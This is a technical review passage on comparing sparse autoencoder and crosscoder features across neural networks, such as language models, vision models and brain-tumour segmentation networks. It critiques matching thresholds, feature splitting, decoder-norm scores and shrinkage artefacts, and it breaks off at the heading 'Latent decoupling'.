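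They then removed pairs whose most activating tokens were things like punctuation, spaces and padding, and pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common. For their main results, they also removed cases in which several features were matched to the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

Lan and colleagues ordered the decoder directions of the remaining pairs so that matched features lined up, then compared the two sets using SVCCA, which does not require them to share a coordinate system. The score was 0.70 for a middle layer of each Gemma-2 model, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer of any model matched no better than chance.

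This is good evidence that the two models arrange some of their features in similar ways. It doesn't show that the other 80% are model-specific, because Lan and colleagues removed many pairs for reasons unrelated to a poor match. A feature for commas, for example, could be removed even if it had a perfect partner. They also recorded activations on only 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would probably never activate in that sample, so it could not be matched.

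Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the cosine and the activation measure can disagree completely, even within one network. Two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, for example if one responds to swelling on the left of the brain and the other to swelling on the right. Their cosine is then 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, if edges and swelling always occurred together in equal strength, an edge feature in one dictionary and a swelling feature in the other would have perfectly matching activations but perpendicular directions.

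One can also compare two features by how the model's output changes when each is removed. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the network is linear, this causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two feature directions after the network has transformed them. It therefore can't be larger than the activation similarity. But features with perpendicular directions can still have the same effect on the output, because the later layers may map both directions to the same one.

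Activation similarity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, and found that the same five differed from one another 2.57% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The gap did not appear consistently in larger models. Still, it gives analysts comparing networks trained on different groups' data a reason to report results separately for each group's inputs.

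### What the threshold does to the percentage

In the three-feature example, the best pairing gives 100% shared features at a threshold of 0.3, 67% at 0.7 and 33% at 0.82. Real dictionaries are almost as sensitive. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the rule of Paulo and Belrose to compare dictionaries trained on 50 million activations with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. For the language model Qwen3-8B, these percentages of features counted as shared:

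| Type of dictionary | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |

Both dictionaries in each comparison describe the same network, so the unmatched features don't reflect differences between networks. The BatchTopK dictionaries look more reproducible at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but the L1 dictionaries look more reproducible at 0.7.

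A low threshold lets in bad matches. In Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues show a pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 in which one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. Paulo and Belrose found that similarities tended to fall into a high group and a low group, which gives some justification for placing the threshold between them. But about 31% of the BatchTopK features in the table count as shared at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, so there is no clean gap for those dictionaries. Reporting the percentage at several thresholds, as Ghosh and colleagues do, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the threshold.

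### When one feature becomes two

Two dictionaries often divide the network's information into different pieces, especially if one is larger, but one-to-one matching assumes that the pieces are the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites an example from Anthropic's earlier work, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols). In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. One-to-one matching can pair the original feature with only one of these, so the other two look model-specific.

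Suvorikova and colleagues work out what happens to the activation similarity in the simplest case, where each part copies the original feature's strength on some of the inputs and is zero on the rest. They use an uncentred version of the correlation, which doesn't subtract the averages:

similarity = mean of uv ÷ √(mean of u² × mean of v²)

Suppose the original has strength 1 on each of four inputs, and one part has strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean of uv is 0.5, the mean of u² is 1 and the mean of v² is 0.5, so the similarity is 0.5 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.71. In general, a part's similarity to the original is the square root of its share of the original's energy, which is the sum of squared strengths over inputs.

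If a feature splits equally into two, each half just passes a similarity threshold of 0.7, but only one half can be matched to the original. If it splits equally into three, each part has a similarity of 0.58 to the original, so none passes, and the original and all three parts look model-specific. If it splits into two parts with 80% and 20% of the energy, their similarities to the original are 0.89 and 0.45.

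One dictionary may split a feature into two where the other keeps it whole. If both parts keep the original's direction, each has a cosine similarity of 1 with it, but one-to-one matching pairs only one of them and counts the other as model-specific. The network whose dictionary splits features more finely will then seem to have more features of its own.

A related problem is absorption. One dictionary may have a general feature for words that begin with L and a specific one for "lion", both active on that word. In another dictionary, the "lion" feature may also encode the fact that the word begins with L, so the general feature does not activate on "lion". The two dictionaries' general features then activate on slightly different inputs.

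Nearest-neighbour matching handles a split better because both parts can be matched to the original, but it doesn't show that they are parts of the same feature. Suvorikova and colleagues propose optimal transport, a method for finding the way to move material from one set of places to another with the lowest total penalty. Each feature has an amount of material equal to its share of its dictionary's energy, and the penalty is higher for moving material between dissimilar features. In a simple split, the method moves some of the original's material to each part, in proportion to the part's energy.

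The result is a set of fractions, whereas one-to-one matching reports only whether a pair passes or fails. For example, two of the TinyStories-1M dictionaries contained a pair of features whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". The first feature sent 98.75% of its material to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of what the second received. So the first corresponds almost entirely to part of the second, which also covers things that the first does not.

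The transport costs also indicate where dictionaries differ. In three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues sorted features by energy. The features that held about 50% of the energy accounted for 16% to 29% of the total cost, while the weakest or rarest, which held about 10%, accounted for 28% to 40%. Because these dictionaries differed only in their random seed, a weak or rare feature without a counterpart is poor evidence that two networks differ.

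### Matching the brain-scan networks

Ahmed and colleagues applied one-to-one matching to the four brain-scan networks described earlier. The healthy scans came from IXI, a public collection, and the glioma scans from the 2023 edition of BraTS, a competition in outlining brain tumours. All were T1-weighted MRI scans, resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The main network was SegFormer-B4, a transformer that assigns a class to every pixel. Ahmed and colleagues trained a BatchTopK dictionary on a middle layer of each network, using that network's group of scans. Each dictionary had an average of 32 active features and 16 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions.

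They named features by measuring where each one was active. For the images that activated a feature most, they laid a map of its strength over the scan and calculated what fraction of its activity fell within each labelled region. A feature with 80% of its activity inside areas of edema (swelling) would count as an edema feature. They also measured whether the activity was concentrated or spread out, how deep in the brain it lay, and whether it followed the edge of the brain or of a tumour.

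The researchers also used these names to compare SegFormer with U-Net, an older convolutional design, without matching any directions. On 100 adult cases, tumour features made up 28.8% of SegFormer's feature activity and 2.8% of U-Net's.

To match the SegFormer dictionaries, they used the encoder and decoder rule with a threshold of 0.8, which they chose after trying several values. The percentages of shared features were:

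| | Adult glioma | Paediatric glioma | Sub-Saharan African glioma | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult glioma | – | 58.9% | 43.2% | 36.1% |
| Paediatric glioma | 58.9% | – | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| Sub-Saharan African glioma | 43.2% | 33.9% | – | 19.2% |
| Healthy | 36.1% | 28.9% | 19.2% | – |

Ahmed and colleagues observe that glioma networks share more with one another than with the healthy network, which would make sense if they have tumour features in common. But the adult glioma and healthy networks share 36.1%, more than the 33.9% that the paediatric and Sub-Saharan networks share.

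Cosines between these networks mean little unless the networks share coordinates. Ahmed and colleagues describe the networks as trained independently and don't say whether they started from the same weights. If the coordinates were unrelated, the cosines should have been close to zero, since two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. But more than half of the adult features had a paediatric partner with a cosine above 0.8, which suggests that the coordinates were related.

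Another result suggests the same thing. When Ahmed and colleagues matched the adult and paediatric features by encoder direction alone, the decoder directions gave the same partner for 99% of features. Ghosh and colleagues found agreement of only 47% to 85% between dictionaries of a single network. The most likely explanation for the higher agreement is that the networks, the dictionaries or both started from the same weights. SegFormer users often start from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, and if Ahmed and colleagues did so for all four networks, the cosines are meaningful.

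If the dictionaries also started from identical random weights, some of the matches may not reflect anything the dictionaries learned. A dead feature receives almost no training and stays close to its initial direction, so dead features in the two dictionaries would match almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues do not mention removing dead features before matching.

The paper's only chance baseline for the matching is shuffled pairing, which compares the average similarity of matched features with that of random pairs. The matching rule beat this baseline by a wide margin, and by more than the alternatives did, but it had already discarded every pair with a similarity below 0.8. A second network trained on adult scans would be a more useful baseline. If two adult networks shared only 60% of their features, the 58.9% would be almost no evidence about children.

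Scanner quality could explain at least some of the differences. Ahmed and colleagues suggest it is the likely reason for the low overlap with the Sub-Saharan network, and they note that those patients are adults too. None of their experiments separates the effect of the scanners from the effect of the patients.

The groups also differ in size, with 1,251 adult scans, 576 healthy, 99 paediatric and 60 Sub-Saharan. Ghosh and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on less data matches a reference dictionary less well. For a BatchTopK dictionary of Gemma-2-2B, the shared percentage at a threshold of 0.7 was 2% with 5 million activations and 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with 5 million. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the paediatric group is nearly as small as the Sub-Saharan one but overlaps most with the adults.

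Training each dictionary only on its own group's scans also changes both the network and the inputs, as in the diagonal of the two-by-two table. The Sub-Saharan network may be able to detect something that its 60 scans rarely contain, but its dictionary would have no feature for it. The healthy network's task differed too, with nine anatomical classes instead of the four used for glioma.

### Changing the features in the brain-scan networks

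Ahmed and colleagues also changed feature strengths while the networks ran, to see whether the features affect the outlines. In one test, they encoded the same activation with the adult and paediatric dictionaries and replaced the adult strengths with the paediatric ones. Shared features stayed active in the same places, while the activity of unshared features became diffuse or disappeared. They count this as causal evidence that shared features are interchangeable. But the result follows largely from the matching rule, since two features with nearly the same encoder direction will respond almost identically to the same activation.

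The other tests measured the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect outline scores 100%. The main results were:

| Test | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst adult cases | mean Dice | 25.3% | 43.0% |
| Worst paediatric cases | mean Dice | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| Worst Sub-Saharan cases | mean Dice | 59.2% | 63.8% |
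| Adult cases with poor edema outlines | edema Dice | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Adult network on children's scans | edema Dice | 39.4% | 74.2% |
| Paediatric network on adult scans | edema Dice | 45.2% | 49.3% |

For the first three rows, Ahmed and colleagues took the 60 lowest-scoring cases in each glioma group and multiplied the strengths of the most active features by up to five. This recovered 70.6% of the adult cases, 60.0% of the paediatric cases and 63.3% of the Sub-Saharan cases. Their plain-language summary for the ICML conference gives the figure as about 70%, which is true only of the adults. They don't say how large an improvement counts as a recovery.

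They picked these features for being the most active, whether or not another network shared them, and most responded to background tissue. The recoveries show that changing features can repair some outlines, but not that features specific to one group of patients caused the errors.

The fourth row comes from 2,844 adult cases, presumably single scan slices, with edema scores below 50%. Changing edema features recovered 47% of them. The 65.8% must be an average over all adult cases, since every selected case began below 50%.

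The largest gain was for the adult network on children's scans. It marked far too much tissue as edema, and only 22.2% of what it marked was correct. Lowering the strengths of edema features raised that to 73.7%, and the mean Dice score over all classes rose from 67.8% to 76.9%. A standard clean-up step that deletes small isolated regions also helped, raising the edema score to 60.0%. For the children's network on adult scans, the change that gave the best edema score lowered the mean slightly, from 70.6% to 69.2%. Ahmed and colleagues chose the features for these tests by their edema labels, so the gains don't depend on whether the matching sorted them correctly.

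In one test, Ahmed and colleagues steered the adult network with features they had classed as adult-specific. Its performance changed a lot on adult scans but only slightly on the other two glioma groups. Steering with features common to all four networks had little effect on any group, similar to steering with random features. They conclude that the features specific to a population control how well the network performs on it.

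Their definition of a common feature weakens this conclusion. A feature counted as common only if every pair of networks shared it, including pairs with the healthy network, which was not trained on tumours. Tumour features could hardly qualify, and most of the common features responded to background, normal anatomy or boundaries. Even a tumour feature shared by all three glioma networks would count as population-specific. The contrast may therefore be mostly between tumour features and background features, and tumour features should matter more for outlining tumours whichever patients they came from. This explains the weaker effect on the other two groups less easily, but those scans also differ in image quality and in how well the adult network performed on them to begin with. Repeating the test with tumour features only, and comparing those the glioma networks share with those found in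 the adult network alone, would remove the main confound.

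## Learning one dictionary for several models

Matching features between two separately trained dictionaries goes wrong whenever the dictionaries divide the same information differently. A crosscoder avoids this step because it is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once, with one decoder direction per model for each feature. Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders partly to track features across the layers of one model, but the same method works across models.

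### The crosscoder's equations

Run two models on the same token and call their activations x₁ and x₂, which may have different numbers of dimensions. The crosscoder encodes both together into one list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + c)

x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁

x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂

Its loss is the sum of two ordinary SAE losses, one for each model, with the same z in both. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of a feature's two decoder directions, then

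loss = ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ × (the sum of z(n₁ + n₂) over all features)

Take the earlier example of two networks that both detect edges and swelling but use opposite neurons for them. On an input with an edge of strength 2 and swelling of strength 1, the first network's activation is (2, 1) and the second's is (1, 2). Comparing directions by cosine paired edges with swelling. A crosscoder can instead learn an edge feature with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a swelling feature with directions (0, 1) and (1, 0). Strengths of 2 and 1 then rebuild both activations exactly:

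2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1)

2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 2)

A feature counts as the same in both networks if it is active on the same inputs, as in matching by correlation. The calculation does not compare directions in one network with directions in the other.

A crosscoder can also represent a feature that only one model has. In the earlier example, the retrained model had learned to use a third axis, which the original model's dictionary had no entry for. A crosscoder could represent this axis with a feature whose direction is (0, 0, 0) in the original model and (0, 0, 1) in the retrained one.

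### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths of a feature's two decoder directions, n₁ + n₂, instead of joining the directions into one long vector and using its length, √(n₁² + n₂²), because the choice affects whether model-specific features appear at all.

Suppose both models represent some pattern, with strength 1 and directions of length 1. One shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty (leaving out λ). Two separate features, each with a direction in only one model, also add 2, so the penalty favors neither arrangement. If the penalty instead used the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, the shared feature would add √2, or about 1.41, and the separate ones would still add 2. The crosscoder could then lower its penalty by merging two features that are only roughly alike.

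The two penalties also differ in how strongly they shrink small directions. If a feature has length 1 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, the second direction adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the root of the sum of squares. A useless direction in the second model can therefore remain under the root of the sum of squares, while the sum pushes it to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that computing a single length over both models does not produce model-exclusive features.

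Lindsey and colleagues note that the root of squares gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features than the sum does, and they suggest it for uses where model-specific features don't matter. The sum's pressure towards zero can also remove a direction that the second model does use. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) document this artefact in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and recommend a BatchTopK crosscoder, which ranks features by z(n₁ + n₂).

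### Two scores for the same comparison

After training, the lengths n₁ and n₂ indicate which model a feature belongs to. If the first model has no use for the feature, n₁ should be close to zero. If both models use it equally, the lengths should be similar. Researchers turn the two lengths into a single number, the relative decoder norm, but they don't all use the same formula. Minder and colleagues use

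½ × (1 + (n₂ − n₁) ÷ the larger of n₁ and n₂)

while Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use the second model's share of the total:

n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Both groups credit their formula to Lindsey and colleagues. Both scores are 0 for a feature found only in the first model, 0.5 for an equally shared one and 1 for a feature found only in the second. In between they disagree:

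| n₂ and n₁ | Norm-difference score | Norm-share score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They call a feature chat-only if its value is from 0.9 to 1.0, base-only if it is from 0 to 0.1, and shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the first formula, a chat-only feature's base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. Under the second, with the same cut-off of 0.9, it could be only up to a ninth as long. The feature in the third row would count as shared under the second formula but fall between the categories under the first.

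Readers therefore can't apply one paper's threshold to another paper's results without checking the formula. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new thresholds for every run, so the same pair of lengths could count as shared in one run and model-specific in another.

The scale of the activations also affects the score. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations had larger norms than the base model's, which moved the scores of shared features above 0.5. If the chat model's activations were exactly 1.5 times the base model's, every feature would score 0.67 by their formula, outside the shared range. Rescaling the activations before training prevents this.

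### The same feature, used differently

A feature's two decoder vectors can have equal lengths but point in different directions, so a second measure is the cosine between them. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, the distribution of cosines for shared features peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. They interpret low cosines as "same features, used differently".

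Suppose a feature is active on requests for dangerous information. Its direction in the base model might lead later layers to produce an answer, while its direction in the chat model might lead them to produce a refusal. The crosscoder would have one shared feature, because both models represent such requests, but the cosine similarity between the feature's two directions might be close to zero.

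To check this reading, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made artificial activations with known true features. The cosines fell as they rotated the shared features further between the two artificial models. This confirms that the cosine detects rotation, but a rotated feature may still have the same use. If the later layers changed to match the rotation, the model could still give the same answer to the same request.

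The cosine also requires a common coordinate system, as in matching. A low cosine is expected between networks trained from different random weights, so it is not evidence that they use the feature differently.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both models. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters, one for each model's own features and one for shared features. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, and the two sets together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

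Some of the model-specific features were interpretable. For example, several features specific to the base model represented human-assistant conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues say that they picked their examples by hand and that most model-specific features were not readily interpretable. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which features were active there.

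Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions with a very low or even negative correlation. About as many features were specific to either model, so sorting by length alone would have missed a large part of the possible differences.

It is odd that fine-tuning would remove about as many features as it adds, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers in other comparisons of Anthropic's models. The method doesn't force this result. When they tested the crosscoder on artificial data with unequal numbers of exclusive features, its counts followed the true proportions. One explanation they consider is that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature is active. For example, a feature for refusing a request might come to depend more on the human's wording. The crosscoder would then list the old and new versions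 as two features, each specific to one model, so a single changed feature would be counted as one lost and one learned.

A crosscoder describes the difference between two models through features that only one of them has, unlike a base model's dictionary reused on both. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning makes up more of the total training, but they did not test this.

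### Features over the course of training

Each additional model only adds terms to the sums in the equations. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, so every feature had 30 decoder lengths. They then looked for groups of layers that tended to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The smallest model's middle layers were in a different group from those of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of features in their middle layers, but Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined the features themselves.

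Other researchers have compared snapshots of a single model saved during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 snapshots each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the untrained network to the last of 143,000 training steps. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. They took the length of a feature's decoder vector for each snapshot as a measure of the feature's strength in that snapshot, and plotted how it changed over training.

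Most features followed one of two patterns. Some already existed in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form at around step 1,000 and mostly lasted. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for continuing a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, those that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

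Most features also changed direction sharply at around step 1,000, so their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a feature's directions at two points in training can therefore be low even within a single run, where the numbering of the neurons never changes.

Bayazit and colleagues used fewer snapshots, two or three at a time, from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose snapshots around points where the model's grammar improved suddenly or its activations changed, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens of each model's training data.

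The relative decoder norm covers every feature in the dictionary, and most of them have little to do with grammar. Bayazit and colleagues therefore added a score based on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if a feature's strength were set to zero, then divided the size of this effect in one snapshot by the total across all snapshots. For example, if removing a feature had an effect of 0.1 in the earlier of two snapshots and 0.3 in the later one, the later snapshot's share would be 0.75. They estimated these effects from gradients, and acknowledge that such estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal effect.

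The Pythia comparison used snapshots taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 in the three snapshots, while a feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Overall, the features that mattered shifted from particular words and word fragments to grammatical classes, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, such as one that detected main verbs in English. Later snapshots had more features that worked across several languages, though many of those Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation.

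The snapshots in each comparison come from one training run on one body of text, yet some features are specific to a single snapshot. A difference in training length alone can therefore produce model-specific features, which matters when comparing networks trained on different groups of data. The sub-Saharan and adult brain-scan networks had very different numbers of scans, so they may also have been at different stages of training.

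### What a student takes from its teacher

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, used three-model crosscoders to ask whether on-policy distillation gives a model new features. In this method, a student model writes answers, a stronger teacher scores every token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Yu and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student from each of three teachers. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 32,768 features on the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher.

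With three models, a score between 0 and 1 no longer shows which model a feature leans towards, so they gave each model its own score:

attribution = (‖d‖₁ ÷ √n) for that model ÷ the sum of ‖d‖₁ ÷ √n over all the models

Here d is the feature's decoder direction in a model, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and n is the model's number of dimensions. Dividing by √n corrects for the growth of ‖d‖₁ with the number of entries. A direction of length 1 has a ‖d‖₁ of about 39 if it is spread evenly over the student's 1,536 dimensions, and about 60 if it is spread evenly over the larger teachers' 3,584. Without this division, a feature shared equally by all three models would have an attribution of 0.43 for the teacher instead of 0.33.

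Yu and colleagues say that a model dominates a feature if its attribution for that feature is above 0.5. The distilled student dominated no features in any of the three comparisons. It may still have learned from the teacher, because a feature passed from teacher to student would have an attribution of about 0.5 for each of them and about 0 for the third model, so no model would dominate it.

Two other results address that possibility. The student's attributions had the same distribution before and after distillation. On the features that the two larger teachers dominated, the student's average attribution was 0.19 before and after, and no feature's attribution changed by more than 0.015.

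An attribution of 0.19 for each version of the student leaves 0.62 for the teacher, so the student's directions are on average almost a third as strong as the teacher's. Minder and colleagues' formula converts that ratio to a score of about 0.85, which is too low to count as model-specific. The student probably has weaker forms of the teacher's "own" features.

Yu and colleagues also wanted to know whether the student used its features differently after training. A crosscoder can't show this directly, because it gives each feature one strength for all the models. Encoding one version of the student through its own part of the encoder doesn't work either. The two versions' activations differed by only 7% to 12%, so training the crosscoder fixed the sum of their encoder weights but hardly affected how that sum was divided between them. For example, if both activations are 2, weights of 0.5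 and 0.5 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But encoding each version separately with the second pair would give 1.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, even though their activations are identical.

The swap readout puts the same student's activation into both student slots and keeps the teacher's activation in the third, so only the sum of the two student slots' weights matters. The analyst does this once with the student before training and once with the student after training, then compares the resulting strengths.

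On 3 million held-out tokens, every feature that was active at least ten times in one version of the student was also active in the other. Between 98.2% and 99.6% of frequently used features had a change of less than 20% in how often they were active. With the teacher that had the strongest effect, the features that changed most included some for words that steer a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, and 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student.

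Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation changes how much the student uses features it already shares with the teacher and adds no new ones. Their three cases are a weak test of the second half of that claim:

| Teacher | Features the teacher dominates | Share of the teacher's accuracy advantage that the student gained |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 0 | 80% |
| Skywork | 42 | 26% |
| R1-7B | 30 | 9% |

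The student learned a lot from only one teacher, and that teacher had no features of its own to pass on. The crosscoders also left about a fifth of the students' variance unexplained, so they may have missed some new features. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on solutions written by a separate, stronger model did introduce features, so their result can't be assumed to hold whenever a model is trained on another model's output.

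### Separate encoders and one dictionary

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength shared by all the models, which makes it hard to check whether the feature behaves similarly in two of them. If each model has its own encoder, one can encode the same input separately for each model and see whether the same features become active.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) learned one dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision models: DinoV2, trained on images without labels; SigLIP, trained on images paired with text; and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet photographs. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the resulting feature strengths to rebuild the activations of all three. They then updated that model's encoder and decoder.

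They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each feature was active across the three models. The score is −(the sum of p log p) ÷ log 3, where p is each model's share of the times the feature is active. A feature scores 1 if all three models use it equally, log 2 ÷ log 3 (about 0.63) if only two models use it and do so equally, and 0 if only one model uses it.

The scores had two peaks, one at 1, with over 1,000 features, and one at about 0.6, which fits features that only two of the three models use. Few features scored below 0.2. Those active only for DinoV2 included converging perspective lines and tilted views of a scene. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image. But the three models also differ in training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data and training method.

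An entropy of 1 shows that the models use a feature equally often, but they could use it on different images. When a feature was active for DinoV2, it was active for all three models on the same image patch 27% of the time, compared with 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For the hundred or so most important features, the figure was between 50% and 80%. "Universal" therefore fairly describes the most important features but not most of the dictionary.

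The training rule also favours shared features. The feature strengths computed from one model have to reconstruct the activations of all three, so a feature that only DinoV2 has helps with just one of the three reconstructions. This is partly why few features are specific to one model.

Thasarathan and colleagues also matched their dictionary to SAEs trained on each model alone. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, 38% of features had a match for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. They take the low figures as evidence that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of the same network can differ in many of their features when only the random seed changes. Without a second separately trained SAE for each model as a baseline, we can't tell how much of the mismatch is due to joint training.

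### Testing whether a dictionary is really shared

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary for four small language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The dictionary has 32,768 features, 128 of which are active at a time. They aligned the four models' tokens by extending the method of Jiralerspong and Bricken, then trained the dictionary on 3.9 million aligned positions.

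Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the method chooses one set of active features for all four models. It divides each model's vector of feature strengths by the vector's length, adds the four results, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. The division keeps models with large activations from dominating the choice, since typical activation sizes differ between the models by a factor of about a thousand. In an early version without this step, Gemma had 93% of the influence over the choice. Adding it brought each model's share to about a quarter.

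Selecting features jointly makes the models look similar because all four have to use the same 128. So in the other half of the training steps, selection uses only one model, chosen at random. The training loss also requires the feature strengths from each model to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

Ognev and colleagues then tested whether the agreement survives when each model chooses its features alone. For each feature, they took the 50 positions in the text where it was strongest in each model and counted how many coincided across the models. The medians were:

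| Method | Choosing together | Choosing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| SPARC | 34 | 0 |
| Universal SAE | – | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 13.5 |

SPARC, an earlier method that also chooses features jointly, looked as good as SharedSAE when the models chose together. When each model chose alone, the typical SPARC feature had no overlap, so the first column by itself would be misleading. Ognev and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much of the dictionary each model used, rather than to outright disagreement. Alone, Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's features, while the other models used most of them.

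By other measures, the sharing in SharedSAE is substantial but incomplete. For a typical token, all four models independently chose the same 59 of 128 features. The dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model alone and 57.4% for a crosscoder. A description written for a feature in one model usually fitted the other models too. But scores for what a feature responds to and how it affects the output were only moderately correlated between models, at 0.52 and 0.48, so a feature with the same meaning in two models may still have a different role in each.

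Some of this agreement comes from the training rather than the models. When Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement to reconstruct the other models' activations, again in an early version, the overlap fell from 20 positions to 10. They also froze the finished dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, a model not used to train the dictionary. This reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as an SAE trained on that model alone. This shows that the dictionary isn't tied to the four original models, although the new encoder also learned to activate the same positions as their encoders.

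The model-specific features were the least stable part of the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues counted a feature as used by a model if the model selected it on at least 0.1% of tokens. On a sample of 100,000 tokens, all four models used 10,776 features, two or three models used 1,650, and a single model used 1,144. They had previously made the same count on 20,000 tokens. Of the features that all four models used in the smaller sample, 92% kept that status in the larger one, compared with 22% of the features that only one model used. Another 36% of these single-model features turned out to be shared, and the remaining 42% fell below the cut-off in every model.

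## Features wrongly marked as model-specific

Minder and colleagues showed that when a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty gives a feature a decoder direction of zero length in one model, that model often has the feature anyway. They traced these false absences to two errors, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and devised a test that can detect both.

### Complete shrinkage

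Complete shrinkage can occur when both models have a feature but one has it only weakly. The L1 penalty then pushes that model's decoder direction for the feature to zero.

Suppose a feature has strength 0.5, with a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With λ at 0.32, as in the earlier SAE example, the crosscoder's loss depends on the base direction like this:

| Base direction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
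|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.3 | 0 | 0.32 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Length 0 | (0.5 × 0.3)² = 0.0225 | 0.32 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.16 | 0.1825 |

Dropping the base direction entirely gives the lowest loss. The penalty also shortens the chat direction, to 0.68, but does not remove it. By the formula of Minder and colleagues, the feature's norm score should be 0.85, which is too low to count as chat-only. After training it is 1, so the feature is wrongly marked as chat-only.

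The base model's activation still contains the feature, but the dictionary no longer reconstructs it there, so the feature becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

### Latent decoupling

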